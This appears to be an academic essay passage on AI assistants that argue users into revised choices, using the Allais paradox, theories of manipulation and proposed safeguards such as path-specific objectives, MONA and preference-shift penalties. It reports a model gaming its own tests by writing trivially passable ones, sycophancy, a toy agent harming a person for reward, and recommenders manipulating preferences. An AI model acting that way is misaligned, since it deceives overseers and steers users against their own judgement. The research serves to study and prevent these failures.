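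## Whether a revised choice corrects an error or creates a preference

An assistant that persuades a user to choose SS' and then classifies her as a cautious investor may have helped her see what she already wanted, or it may have given her a preference for caution that she did not have before. Her answers look the same either way. Any system that replaces first choices with revised ones assumes that the later answer is the better guide, and there is a familiar argument for that assumption.

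### The argument for trusting revised choices

The argument has three premises:

1. After reading an argument, a person has more information than when she first chose.
2. The added information is true and relevant to the choice.
3. Preferences that she forms with more true and relevant information better represent what she wants.

If all three hold, a system acting for her should go by her revised choice and set the first one aside.

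The third premise comes from ideal-adviser accounts. In Peter Railton's 1986 version, what is good for someone is what he would want for his actual self if he were fully informed and thinking clearly. Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie does not know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. If he knew, he would want his actual self to drink clear fluids. Michael Smith gave a related account of reasons in 1994, on which a person has reason to do what she would advise herself to do if she were fully rational.

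Benjamin and colleagues base their experiment on accounts of this kind. They claim that a second look, with the inconsistency in view, brings people closer to ideal conditions, even if their students didn't reach them, and that choices made closer to those conditions deserve more weight.

### Testing the premises

Lonnie had a fact wrong, whereas someone facing Allais's problems already knows every prize and probability. Savage's table shows her how her two choices are related and gives her a way of comparing the options that she may not have thought of. That is information in a loose sense, so the first premise still holds. But her case is weaker than Lonnie's, because she held no false belief that would explain her first choice.

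Savage's and Allais's arguments both contain truths, and the two men disagreed about which of those truths are relevant to the choice. Saying that only Savage's are relevant already takes his side. But if both arguments are relevant, we need a reason to call someone who has read only one of them well informed.

In Osnabrück, opposite arguments both succeeded. This does not refute the third premise outright, because the two texts went to different people. Perhaps each text helped the people it persuaded to choose according to what they already valued, which was consistency for those who followed Savage and security for those who followed Allais.

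The premise fails for anyone whom both arguments would move in turn. Suppose a woman starts at SR', reads Savage and switches to SS', then reads Allais and switches back. She has more information at each stage, so by the third premise SS' represents her better than SR', and then SR' represents her better than SS'. Both can be true only if what she wants changed along the way, in which case the arguments did not reveal a fixed preference. Nobody knows how common such people are, because each Osnabrück participant read only one text.

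One repair is to say that only *all* the relevant information counts. Partial information can then do harm. If the woman would choose SR' after reading both sides, she had the right answer before she read anything, and reading only Savage's text left her with more information but a worse answer. Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, citing the economic theory of the second best, on which meeting more of the conditions for an ideal outcome can make things worse if one is still missing. They reply that their students' choices showed no sign of changing direction during a session. This is weak reassurance, because prompts that always point out inconsistencies would tend to move people steadily towards consistency, whether or not full information would lead them there.

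Even full information may not determine a single answer. If the order of the arguments matters, an ideal adviser who read Savage last might recommend SS', and one who read Allais last might recommend SR'. This is especially awkward for Smith, whose account requires fully rational people to agree on what to want in the same circumstances. The weaker premise that true and relevant information usually helps is easier to accept, though it is plausible when someone has misread the odds and much less so when she has heard only one side of a dispute.

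### What Savage meant by an error

Savage wrote that he had "corrected an error" when he reversed his preference in Problem 2. He admitted that preferences are subjective and so, in an important sense, cannot be wrong, but he thought they could be wrong in another sense. His example was a man buying a car for $2,134.56. A radio would bring the price to $2,228.41, and the difference seems trifling to him. Then he realizes that he would never pay $93.85 for a radio if he already owned the car, and he concludes that he was about to make a mistake.

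Dietrich and colleagues think the same psychology is at work in both cases. A difference seems smaller next to large numbers, so $93.85 seems small next to the price of a car, and one percentage point seems small next to 90%. But Savage never says why the comparison between small numbers is the correct one. The buyer may be too careless when he adds the radio to a large bill, or too stingy when he considers it by itself. Because his choices are inconsistent, at least one must be wrong, but the inconsistency doesn't show which.

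Dietrich and colleagues defend Savage's reasoning against a different objection. The philosopher John Broome doubts that people can reason from the belief that rationality requires certain preferences to actually having them, because a person can approve of a rule without its steps seeming right to her. Savage reasoned about the gambles themselves, by setting aside the tickets on which they pay the same, and never used the premise that rationality requires him to obey P2. Anyone who finds each step convincing can reason in the same way. Savage therefore succeeds in showing that a person can reach a preference that fits the axiom by thinking, without simply obeying a theory.

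Savage's change of mind does not justify correcting other people. An economist or an assistant who wants to override someone's first choice needs to find a fault in how she reached it, and nearly everybody must recognise it as a fault. Dietrich and colleagues look for such a fault in Savage's own first answer and do not find one. Allais had stated the prizes and odds plainly, and nothing suggests that Savage misread them. He made no slip in reasoning, because he answered without reasoning, and he did not act against his better judgement. He reached his second answer through an argument, but that did not make it more secure, because the argument started from another immediate reaction, this time to the table. He settled on SS' because he approved of viewing the problem in that layout. Another person may not approve, and a guide who shows her the table and records her answer has not asked whether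 she does.

### The rational person inside

Many behavioural economists think they can work out what a person would have chosen without her psychological quirks. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this preference purification. In a well-known version, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein ask what people would choose if they had full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that this approach treats every human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. In this picture, the inner agent has complete and consistent preferences, and errors arise when the shell interferes. The economists who use it don't explain how the inner agent thinks or why its preferences would be complete.

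Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. If two energy suppliers sell an identical product and a household picks the more expensive tariff, we can safely assume it wanted to pay less. Other cases have no such benchmark. In a 1990 experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, students who had just received a coffee mug valued it at a median of $7.12, while the median was $3.12 for students who could choose between the mug and money. Being told that the mug is already yours seems a poor reason to value it at more than twice as much, but it doesn't follow that $7.12 is too high or that $3.12 is too low.

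A thought experiment extends the point to someone with no limitations. Joe goes to a cafeteria and takes cream cake or fruit, whichever is nearer the front of the counter. SuperReasoner is Joe with the same feelings but perfect attention, information, intelligence and self-control. He knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. Suppose these facts do not settle which is better for him overall. He still feels drawn to whatever is at the front, and he breaks no principle of sound reasoning by taking it. If somebody insists that a rational agent must have a fixed preference, SuperReasoner can make one up, but it will not reveal what Joe wanted all along.

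The same may be true of someone who chose SR'. Suppose she understands the odds perfectly, accepts independence and agrees to change one of her answers. Unless she already has a settled attitude to risk that gives her a reason to choose SS' over RR' or the reverse, she has to create one, and features of the conversation can influence which one she creates.

According to Benjamin and colleagues, Hausman treats purified preferences as an account of what matters most to a real person, which she can confirm or dispute. He does not think that they must exist somewhere in the mind. He also does not fully endorse the purification approach, as Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden acknowledge in their reply to him, *‘On the Econ within’* (2016). *The econ within or the econ above* offers another defence, which replaces procedural rationality with structural rationality. As these terms are usually understood,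 procedural rationality concerns how well someone reasons, and structural rationality concerns whether her attitudes fit together. Purified preferences would then be a coherent version of the person's own attitudes and would not require an inner reasoner.

This answers the psychological objection, and Hausman's suggestion has the merit of giving the person a say. But neither settles how a preference learner should treat SR', because SS' and RR' are both coherent and a user may confirm whichever one the guide proposes.

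### Gilboa's test

Gilboa (2010), in *Questions in Decision Theory*, proposes a test of rationality that does not rely on any hidden preference. Behaviour is irrational if the person wants to change it once someone has explained the analysis of it to her, without giving her new facts. By this test, someone who regrets a bet because it lost may have been rational, but someone who regrets her choices only because a theorist has shown her that they form a cycle was not.

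Gilboa applies the test to two people, A and B, who both give the Allais pattern and then hear an explanation of the independence axiom. A understands it and wants to change her answers, while B does not understand it at all. By the test, A was irrational and B was rational. Gilboa accepts this result because he wants the word "rational" to serve a practical purpose. If people regret their choices after hearing the theory, then teaching it will help them by their own standards. If they don't, their behaviour will persist, and theorists should change the theory. B's case is more troubling for a preference learner, which would treat her SR' as settled although a clearer explanation might have changed her mind.

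The test also assumes that there is only one analysis to explain. Dietrich and colleagues take Gilboa to mean the analysis given by standard decision theory. But in Osnabrück many answers changed after Savage's text and many after Allais's, so people on either side can fail the test. A person who would give way to each argument in turn fails it whatever she chooses. Switching is not enough to fail, though, because the test is about regret, and people also switch out of politeness or deference. Gilboa himself says that choices alone cannot settle the matter and that one has to talk to the person.

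A later refinement by Gilboa and co-authors fits the evidence better. They call a decision objectively rational if one can convince any reasonable person that it is right, and subjectively rational if nobody can convince the decision maker that it is wrong. Objective rationality usually leaves many choices open. On the evidence so far, neither SR' nor SS' is objectively rational, because thoughtful people have kept to each after reading the case against it. Either can still be subjectively rational for a particular person. A revised choice can therefore be an improvement by that person's own standards even if other people shouldn't necessarily copy it.

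### Whether experiments can settle the norm

Gilboa thinks experiments or surveys would have to show which axioms people accept on reflection, and he expects the answer may vary with education, profession or culture. Mongin goes further and proposes that experiments should help decide which theories are rational. The experimenter would collect people's considered judgements as well as their choices, use the judgements to identify a group of rational participants, and give special weight to the rules they endorse. A few of Allais's followers tried this in the 1970s.

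The psychologist Jonathan Baron argues instead that standards for good decisions come from analysing what decisions are for, and that data about what people choose or accept cannot establish them. If such data could establish a standard, the standard could never show that most people are wrong. Savage would probably have agreed. Dietrich and colleagues think he would have kept his principle even if a large experiment had found that most people reject it after reading his argument, because he thought it was close to a rule of logic.

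Baron is right that a count of converts does not prove an axiom. Mongin's proposal also needs a standard for selecting the rational participants. Selecting them for obeying independence would be circular. If they are selected by rules that both sides accept, their judgements may still depend on the order in which they meet the arguments, as those of professional philosophers did. But Baron's view does not help a preference learner much. Even if philosophical analysis established beyond doubt that everyone should obey independence, it would follow only that a user who chose SR' ought to change something. The learner would still have to find out from her whether she is cautious or bold.

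### Three tests for improvable choices

Bernheim and colleagues start by asking whether a choice is improvable, a question that evidence might answer. A choice is improvable if a planner who had the same information, knew exactly what the person cared about and calculated perfectly would have chosen differently. An improvable choice need not be a mistake, because a mental shortcut that sometimes goes wrong may still save enough effort to be worth using.

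Bernheim and colleagues distinguish three ways for a decision to go wrong: people can misunderstand their options, fail to find the best option by their own criteria, or have the wrong criteria. They doubt that evidence could ever prove the third. For example, someone might claim that people who drink a lot of sugary drinks care too little about their health. A researcher might show that these people don't know the risks, but that would be a misunderstanding. If someone knows all the consequences and still thinks the drinks are worth it, there are no further facts to show her. The same is true of a person who understands Savage's table completely and still wants SR'.

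That leaves the first two kinds of failure, and the experiments compared three ways of detecting them. Participants might choose between $25 for sure and an 80% chance of $30, and in another question between a 20% chance of $25 and a 16% chance of $30. The second pair divides each chance of winning in the first by five, so expected utility requires the same choice in both. People typically choose the $25 option more often when it is certain. The table gives this difference in percentage points.

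| Method | Which choices it treats as suspect | Gap | What it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks of understanding | Those where the person misstated the odds or prizes | 15 points when the answers were correct, 8 when they were not | Misunderstanding does not explain the gap |
| Confidence | Those that the person rated below 50 out of 100 | 19 points at higher confidence, −15 at lower | Error explains the *absence* of the gap |
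| Pattern matching | Those that resemble errors in a task with a right answer | 17 points with gambles, 14 in the matching task | Error explains the gap |

In the matching task, every ticket in a bag paid the same amount, but participants had to calculate it, for example by taking 80% of $30. The choice involved no risk and one option was always worth more, so choosing the other was an error.

Further experiments undermined the second and third methods. When 600 new participants explained why they had lacked confidence, their main reason in 87% of choices between gambles did not imply a poor decision. Most often, it was that the gamble they had picked might lose. As for pattern matching, many people had mistaken the riskless task for a gamble, and the resemblance weakened when the screens stressed that there was no risk. Bernheim and colleagues conclude that their data do not support any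 of the explanations under which people's choices between gambles could be improved. The checks of understanding performed best, but they missed about a quarter of the errors in the riskless task, even though it was an easy case for them.

Bernheim and colleagues also argue that wrongly accusing someone of an error is worse than missing one, because the accusation can justify overruling that person. A preference learner that discards first choices treats many of them as errors only because people changed their minds. A sound reason to discard the first choice would still not show that the second is correct, since the second could rest on a different misunderstanding.

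### When guidance becomes manipulation

If nobody can show that the revised choice is correct, how the guide brought it about matters more. Philosophers have three main accounts of what makes an influence manipulative.

On the first account, manipulation *bypasses reason*, changing what someone does without engaging her ability to weigh reasons. In a 2010 paper that Infante and colleagues discuss, Hausman and the philosopher Brynn Welch similarly distinguish rational persuasion from using flaws in people's decision-making to push them towards an option. They object to the second even when it benefits the person, because it reduces her control over her own judgements.

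On the second account, manipulation is *trickery*. In Robert Noggle's 1996 version, a manipulator tries to get someone to believe, want or feel something that the manipulator regards as mistaken or inappropriate. Iago, for example, makes Othello jealous while knowing that Othello has no cause to be. On the third account, manipulation is *pressure* that falls short of force, such as nagging, guilt or the threat of embarrassment.

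Here is how the accounts apply to four things a guide might do with a user who chose SR'.

| What the guide does | Bypasses reason? | Trickery? | Pressure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives Savage's sound argument alone | No, if the argument itself persuades her | Yes, if it hides a reply that the guide takes seriously | No |
| Times the argument for effect | Partly | Yes, if the timing lends it undeserved weight | Yes, if the timing creates a deadline |
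| Neutrally displays the inconsistency | No | No | Little, but more with repetition |
| Tailors its reply to her weak points | Depends on the weak point | Yes, if the reply misleads her | Yes, if it plays on embarrassment |

The first account doesn't explain what is wrong with giving the user only one side's argument. Savage's reasoning addresses her intellect, and she may follow it perfectly, yet the guide has decided the matter by leaving out Allais's case. The trickery account handles this better, because a guide that knows of a serious reply and lets her think there is none gives her a false picture of the debate. But a guide that sincerely thinks Allais's case is worthless would not be tricking her, even though leaving it out would have the same effect on her choice.

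Choosing when to present an argument can be harmless, as when a teacher lets a student struggle with a problem before explaining it. A guide that waits until the user is tired, or has just lost money on a risky investment, may also be offering a sound argument, but the guide is relying on her being less able to question it. The difference is whether the timing makes the listener better or worse able to weigh the argument.

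The neutral display is the least objectionable of the four on all three accounts. A truly neutral display is hard to make, though, because its wording and the choice of which rule to check can each favour one answer.

"Weak points" can mean weaknesses in the user's reasoning or her personal insecurities. If she says she chose S because she would regret ending up with nothing, the guide can take that reason seriously and answer it. But if the guide has learned that she hates to seem bad at mathematics, it can use that insecurity by telling her that people who understand probability choose SS'.

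All such verdicts face two difficulties when the guide is an AI system. First, if a company keeps whichever version of an assistant predicts users best, and that version happens to argue for Savage's axioms, perhaps nobody meant to mislead anyone. On Noggle's account there would then be no manipulation. One can instead consider whether the designers knew what their selection rewarded, or judge the influence by how it affects the user's ability to weigh her reasons. Second, the reasons a guide offers can have no effect on the user's choice. Krügel and colleagues found that people followed advice about as often when the researchers had deleted the argument from it. Someone who defers in this way has not exercised her judgement, even if the argument was good.

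### The defence that all teaching changes preferences

A defender of guided revision can reply that these standards would also condemn education. A music course changes what students want to hear and a statistics course changes which bets they will accept, but people don't usually call the lecturers manipulators. Infante and colleagues raise a related doubt about Hausman and Welch's distinction between persuasion and pushing. The distinction seems to require an inner agent that responds only to reasons, but in real people following an argument is also a psychological process.

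Thaler and Sunstein add that influence is unavoidable. The director of Joe's cafeteria has to put some food at the front of the counter, and if customers have no firm preferences, she cannot give them what they would have chosen anyway. A guide is in a similar position, because it has to present one of the arguments first, and if it says nothing, the user is left with whatever choice the original wording suggested.

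The defence succeeds against anyone who thinks that changing a preference is wrong in itself, but it does not show that all ways of changing one are equally good. A lecturer who explains that past coin tosses don't affect the next one changes how some students bet, but they can check the claim by tossing a coin. According to Gilboa, most people who make mistakes of that kind can come to see their error. Students cannot check Savage's argument in this way, so they depend much more on hearing the objections to it. A lecturer who taught Savage's axioms for a term and never mentioned Allais would be teaching badly, even if everything the lecturer said was true.

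Thaler and Sunstein advise a cafeteria director to arrange the food so that customers are better off by their own judgement. That works when their judgement does not depend on the arrangement. A guide cannot use the user's considered view of the gambles to decide whether to show her Savage's or Allais's argument first, because the order may affect that view. It can instead ask whether she would stand by her revised choice if she knew which arguments the guide had left out and why. If she would not, the guide has no good claim to have taught her anything.

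## Ways to limit steering, and what each leaves unsolved

Besides telling a user what the guide left out, designers can change how the conversation runs, what the learner does with the answers, and which results the system is rewarded for.

### Changing the conversation

Showing everyone both Savage's argument and Allais's stops a guide from steering people by leaving one out, though Kruse's results suggest that many people will still give up their first choices. The guide must also present one argument first, and the order could still steer people.

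If a coin toss decides the order of the arguments, any advantage of coming first or last cancels out in averages over many users. This does much less for an individual. In the belief-adjustment example, the order alone decided whether a person followed the axiom. If a coin sets the order for each person in a group of identical people, about half will follow the axiom and half will not, and the learner will record the coin's effect as a difference in taste.

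People also need a way to keep both choices, or those who really want SR' will have to give it up. Nielsen and Rehbeck offered this option and set no default direction for resolving a conflict. Benjamin and colleagues let students decline to rank options they had chosen in a circle (A over B, B over C, but C over A). Students still revised their choices, and circles fell from 38.1% of those possible to 5.3% by the end of the second session. But tired people use the option too, so "leave both as they are" can mean "I stand by both", "I can't decide" or "please stop". Separate buttons for these would help, though a tired person may press whichever ends the exchange soonest.

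Placebo prompts and control axioms work well for estimating how often people in a group revise for no good reason, but they work badly for individuals. Suppose a user changes her choices to fit a bad rule 31% of the time, the rate in Nielsen and Rehbeck's online study. She would still resist three bad rules in a row with probability 0.69³, or 33%. It would take nine tests to bring that below 5%, and few users of an investment assistant would complete that many.

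Asking again after a delay filters out changes that fade within days or weeks. But it takes time, and some people drop out. Of the 275 Cornell students whom the researchers invited back, 38 did not return. A later answer also isn't automatically better. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food and later tells it to ignore that instruction and order some. Her first request was meant to guard against requests like the second.

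### Changing what the learner records

The AI system should store the user's first choice, the revised choice and everything the user saw in between. The later choices are not enough because, as *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) explains, a user's next prompt may partly reflect the assistant's previous replies, so repeated choices need not show a fixed preference. With a full record, an auditor can detect one-sided review or a pattern in the arguments the system omits, but still can't tell from the record whether the system should act on the first choice or the revised one.

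The learner could also estimate how much of a revision the argument caused. This requires randomly giving some users an argument and others none. If the guide picks the argument to suit the person, as the Osnabrück software did, the learner can't separate the effect of the argument from the kind of person who received it. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) describes the same problem in ordinary training data, where what users care about affects both the prompts they write and the answers they prefer. Randomizing the type of prompt removes the problem.

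Even a good estimate of an argument's effect applies only to a group. Suppose that 53% of violators comply after Savage's argument and that 20% would have complied if simply asked again. If everyone in that 20% also complies after the argument, then the argument caused 33 of every 53 revisions, or 62%. The estimate doesn't show whether it caused a particular user's revision.

A stricter rule counts a revision only if the user keeps it after hearing the opposing argument. This screens out many people who go along with whatever they last heard, but it tests only the revised choice and lets an unchallenged first choice stand by default. If the revision fails and the learner restores SR', it has assumed that the user's first answer was right. The first choice should face the same test, and the learner needs a way to record that neither choice passed.

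### Separating the component that argues from the one that learns

A system that both gives the arguments and learns from the answers can gain by arguing for whatever makes its estimates look good. Designers can split the system into one component that chooses and words the arguments and another that infers preferences. The first component never receives the second's estimates or a reward based on them.

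*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) reviews earlier proposals that separate acting from evaluation in a similar way. In one, designers learn a model of a person's preferences, freeze it, and use it to reward the system, so the system can't raise its score by changing the person. In another, called decoupled approval, the evaluator rates a different action from the one the system took. Here, that would mean rating an argument that the user never read.

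Separating the two components doesn't make the arguments neutral, because the arguing component may have learned a slant elsewhere. A frozen model also goes out of date when the user learns something. If a company tests many pairs of components and keeps the pair that predicts users best, it restores the reward for influence that it had removed from training.

Krueger and colleagues proposed moving learners between groups of users, so that a learner would not benefit from changes it had caused. When Farquhar and colleagues tried this on the simulated news service, readers' preferences drifted more slowly at first but faster later. The rotation made the recommendations more accurate. In that simulation, accurate recommendations show readers the same topics more often, which strengthens their interest in those topics.

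### Removing the reward for influence

Farquhar and colleagues' own method starts by marking part of the world as "delicate", meaning that it is hard to say what would be good for it and easy to do harm by deliberately changing it. A user's preferences are an example. Call them z, and let a be the system's action. An ordinary learner picks the action with the highest expected reward, including any reward it gets by changing z. A path-specific objective instead scores each action by

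U(a, z_ā),

the reward from taking a if her preferences developed as they would have under some default action ā. The preferences in this formula do not depend on a, so the system gains nothing by changing them.

In a toy example, an agent earns points for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and takes the short path. The path-specific agent scores the short path as if the person would still be standing there after a push, so it goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, it takes the short path.

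In the invented example of the Allais chooser above, a path-specific objective that holds her current preferences fixed gives the same scores as initial reward, 60 points for leaving her alone and 35 for persuading her. The two objectives differ if she later reads Savage on her own and her preferences change. The path-specific system then uses her new preferences and chooses S', so it has no reason to argue her back to her old ones.

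This flexibility has a drawback. If the ice-cream agent sometimes moves at random, it will occasionally push the person in by accident and then use the short path. Likewise, an assistant that explained Savage's table for an innocent reason would act on whatever preference resulted.

The method also assumes that actions chosen without an incentive to change the delicate part are unlikely to harm it, which Farquhar and colleagues call stability. Their simulated readers' preferences lacked this stability. Path-specific training slowed the drift in those preferences with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but even a completely random recommender caused some drift. Choices between gambles probably lack stability too, since the order of two arguments or the layout of a table can change them unintentionally. The method is also hard to apply beyond a single step, because experiments alone cannot identify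 what the user's preferences would have been under the default. Designers have to rely on assumptions or a simulation of the user.

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) train a system to maximize only the reward for its next step. That reward includes an overseer's judgement, made without seeing the results, of how useful the step will be later. In one test, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were trivial to pass. With MONA it did not, and its code did better on separate, high-quality tests.

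Persuading the Allais chooser benefits the system only over several later choices, so a system that looks one step ahead would have no reason to persuade her. It would still do so if she rated the persuasive message itself highly. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method cannot prevent sycophancy within a single answer, and that the system still has an incentive to mislead whoever gives the approval. The system may also never learn good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. For that reason, and because they judged the risks from the systems of early 2025 to be limited, they did not recommend the method for those systems.

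### Penalizing changes in preferences

Designers can penalize the system for influencing users instead of removing its reward for doing so. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) train a model on users' past behaviour to predict, before a new recommender is deployed, how it would change users' preferences. They compare those changes with "safe shifts" that they trust not to be especially harmful. One safe shift is no change. The other is the change that would occur if users saw random recommendations, which stands in for having no recommender.

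The penalized recommender maximizes the sum of three scores. Each measures how well the items users chose suit a different set of preferences.

| Preferences used for the score | Trained for engagement only | Trained with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Those users had at the time | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Those they started with | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those they would have had with random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |
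| Total | 6.33 | 16.05 |

The higher total is expected, because the second recommender was trained on it. The more useful finding is that engagement fell by about 30%, which Carroll and colleagues call slight, though a company might disagree. The users were simulated, and the researchers chose a setting in which manipulation would be rewarded.

These scores also rely on knowing users' true preferences. When the researchers instead trained the recommenders on a learned model of the users, that model estimated the unpenalized recommender's total at 7.17, but the true total was 3.36. The model still ranked the two recommenders correctly, but an auditor relying on its estimates would have underestimated the harm.

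If the Allais chooser would have kept her original preferences without the guide, leaving her alone gets 60 on each of the three scores, for a total of 180. Persuading her gets 75 by her preferences at the time and 35 on each of the other two, for a total of 145. The penalty protects her from an unwanted argument, but it would also discourage the system from telling her that she had misread the odds, because the correction would lower the two scores based on her uncorrected preferences. Carroll and colleagues accept that their list of safe shifts is incomplete and that the method will penalize some harmless systems.

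Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, try to allow good influence by setting limits instead of applying a single penalty. A system may improve the user's well-being only in ways that keep the change in her preferences within bounds, do not set her immediate wants against her long-term values, and leave her content with what happened. They also distinguish the system's actions from the structure of the interaction, which designers and institutions control. In guided reflection, that structure would include the layout of the gambles and the list of available replies.

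The proposal is a mathematical sketch without an experiment. Its test of contentment relies on the user's judgment at the end, so if Savage's argument has changed her preferences, she could approve of the change because of that argument. Protection against steering therefore depends mostly on the bound on how far her preferences may move, which somebody has to set.

### One Allais chooser, from first choice to record

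Several of these safeguards can work together. Suppose an investment assistant wants to learn one user's attitude to risk, and proceeds as follows.

1. She answers both problems in plain text and chooses SR'. The system saves her answers with the exact wording and layout.
2. Later in the same session, it repeats both problems with the options in swapped positions, to catch slips. She chooses SR' again.
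3. It shows her the two answers together, explains the independence axiom, and adds that thoughtful people disagree about it. She can change either answer, keep both or say that she is unsure. A coin toss decides which problem appears on top. She keeps both.
4. The arguing component, which cannot see the learner's estimates, gives her Savage's and Allais's arguments at similar length. A coin toss puts Savage first. She chooses again and stays at SR'.
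5. Two weeks later she answers the problems afresh, still with SR', and reads the arguments in the opposite order. This time she moves to SS'.
6. The system lists what it showed her and what it left out, such as Hagen's objection to Savage's table, and offers to show her the rest. She reads it and says she doesn't know which answer she prefers.

The learner should now record "unsettled" and keep both SR' and SS', along with the order of the arguments that came before each. Other users would produce different records.

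| Choice after Savage, then Allais | Choice after Allais, then Savage | What the learner records |
|---|---|---|
| SS' | SS' | Settled on SS', if she confirms it in step 6 |
| SR' | SR' | Settled on SR', if she confirms it; no ratio of u(5) to u(1) fits |
| SR' | SS' | Unsettled; keep both |
| RR' | SS' | Consistent both times, but attitude to risk unsettled; keep SR', RR' and SS' |

An unsettled record is still useful. SR' and SS' both lead to the sure million in Problem 1, so the assistant can take it for her. They lead to different choices in Problem 2, so the assistant should leave that decision to her. It should not average the two answers into a moderate taste for risk, because she never expressed one.

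The second session mainly protects people who are easily led. Suppose a user sides with the last argument she reads 80% of the time, independently each time. After the first session alone, which ended with Allais, the learner would record SR' with probability 80% and SS' with probability 20%. After both sessions, it would have recorded SR' twice with probability 0.8 × 0.2, or 16%, and SS' twice with the same probability. In the remaining 68% of cases it would correctly record her as unsettled. The procedure no longer favours one side, but it still records a settled preference for about a third of people like her, who have none, unless step 6 catches them.

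### Limits of the whole approach

A designer who randomizes the order of two arguments still has to choose which two to present. Savage's and Allais's are the most famous, but the designer could have included Samuelson's defence of independence or left out Hagen's objection.

Presenting both sides can also make a weak view seem stronger than it is. Savage and Allais both accepted that a person shouldn't take a gamble with uniformly worse chances. A guide that gave equal space to an argument against this rule would suggest a serious dispute where the two agreed. To avoid that, the guide has to judge which disagreements are serious, and this judgement is another way to steer.

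The extra questions take time and money. The Cornell students who came twice spent about 64 minutes on the survey the first time and 53 the second, and they received $40.25 for each session. An assistant could justify something similar before investing someone's retirement savings, but not before recommending a restaurant. For small decisions, it would do better to keep the person's first choice, avoid arguing, and infer nothing long-term from it.

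An AI system that never influences people cannot teach them. Carroll and colleagues note that influence may be the main reason to use educational assistants and therapy chatbots. They found no objective that reliably allows good influence and prevents bad influence, but they remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count. This is less reassuring for a system that explains Savage's table to millions of people in the same order than for a friend who explains it once.

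### What European law covers

The European Union's AI Act regulates some kinds of steering. *Boundaries Of AI* (2026), a summary by the Belgian law firm Simont Braun, explains that Article 5 prohibits certain manipulative practices and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities. The prohibitions have applied since February 2025 and target significantly harmful effects. The European Commission's guidelines on them are not binding and had not yet received formal approval in January 2026.

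The firm's examples include a game that uses personalized rewards to addict children, and systems that target older people with deceptive offers. An assistant that gives a healthy adult a sound but one-sided argument for caution is very different from both. It would be more like them if it exploited an older customer's confusion about probabilities to sell her an unsuitable investment.

Article 50 of the same law requires providers to tell people that they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious. They must do so clearly and no later than the first interaction. National Law Review's *EU AI Act* reports that the Commission published final guidelines on the article on 20 July 2026, which are also non-binding. With this disclosure, a user knows that an AI system is giving her the arguments, but not which arguments it has left out. The experiment by Krügel and colleagues also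 suggests that knowing the adviser is an AI system may not make her less likely to follow its advice.
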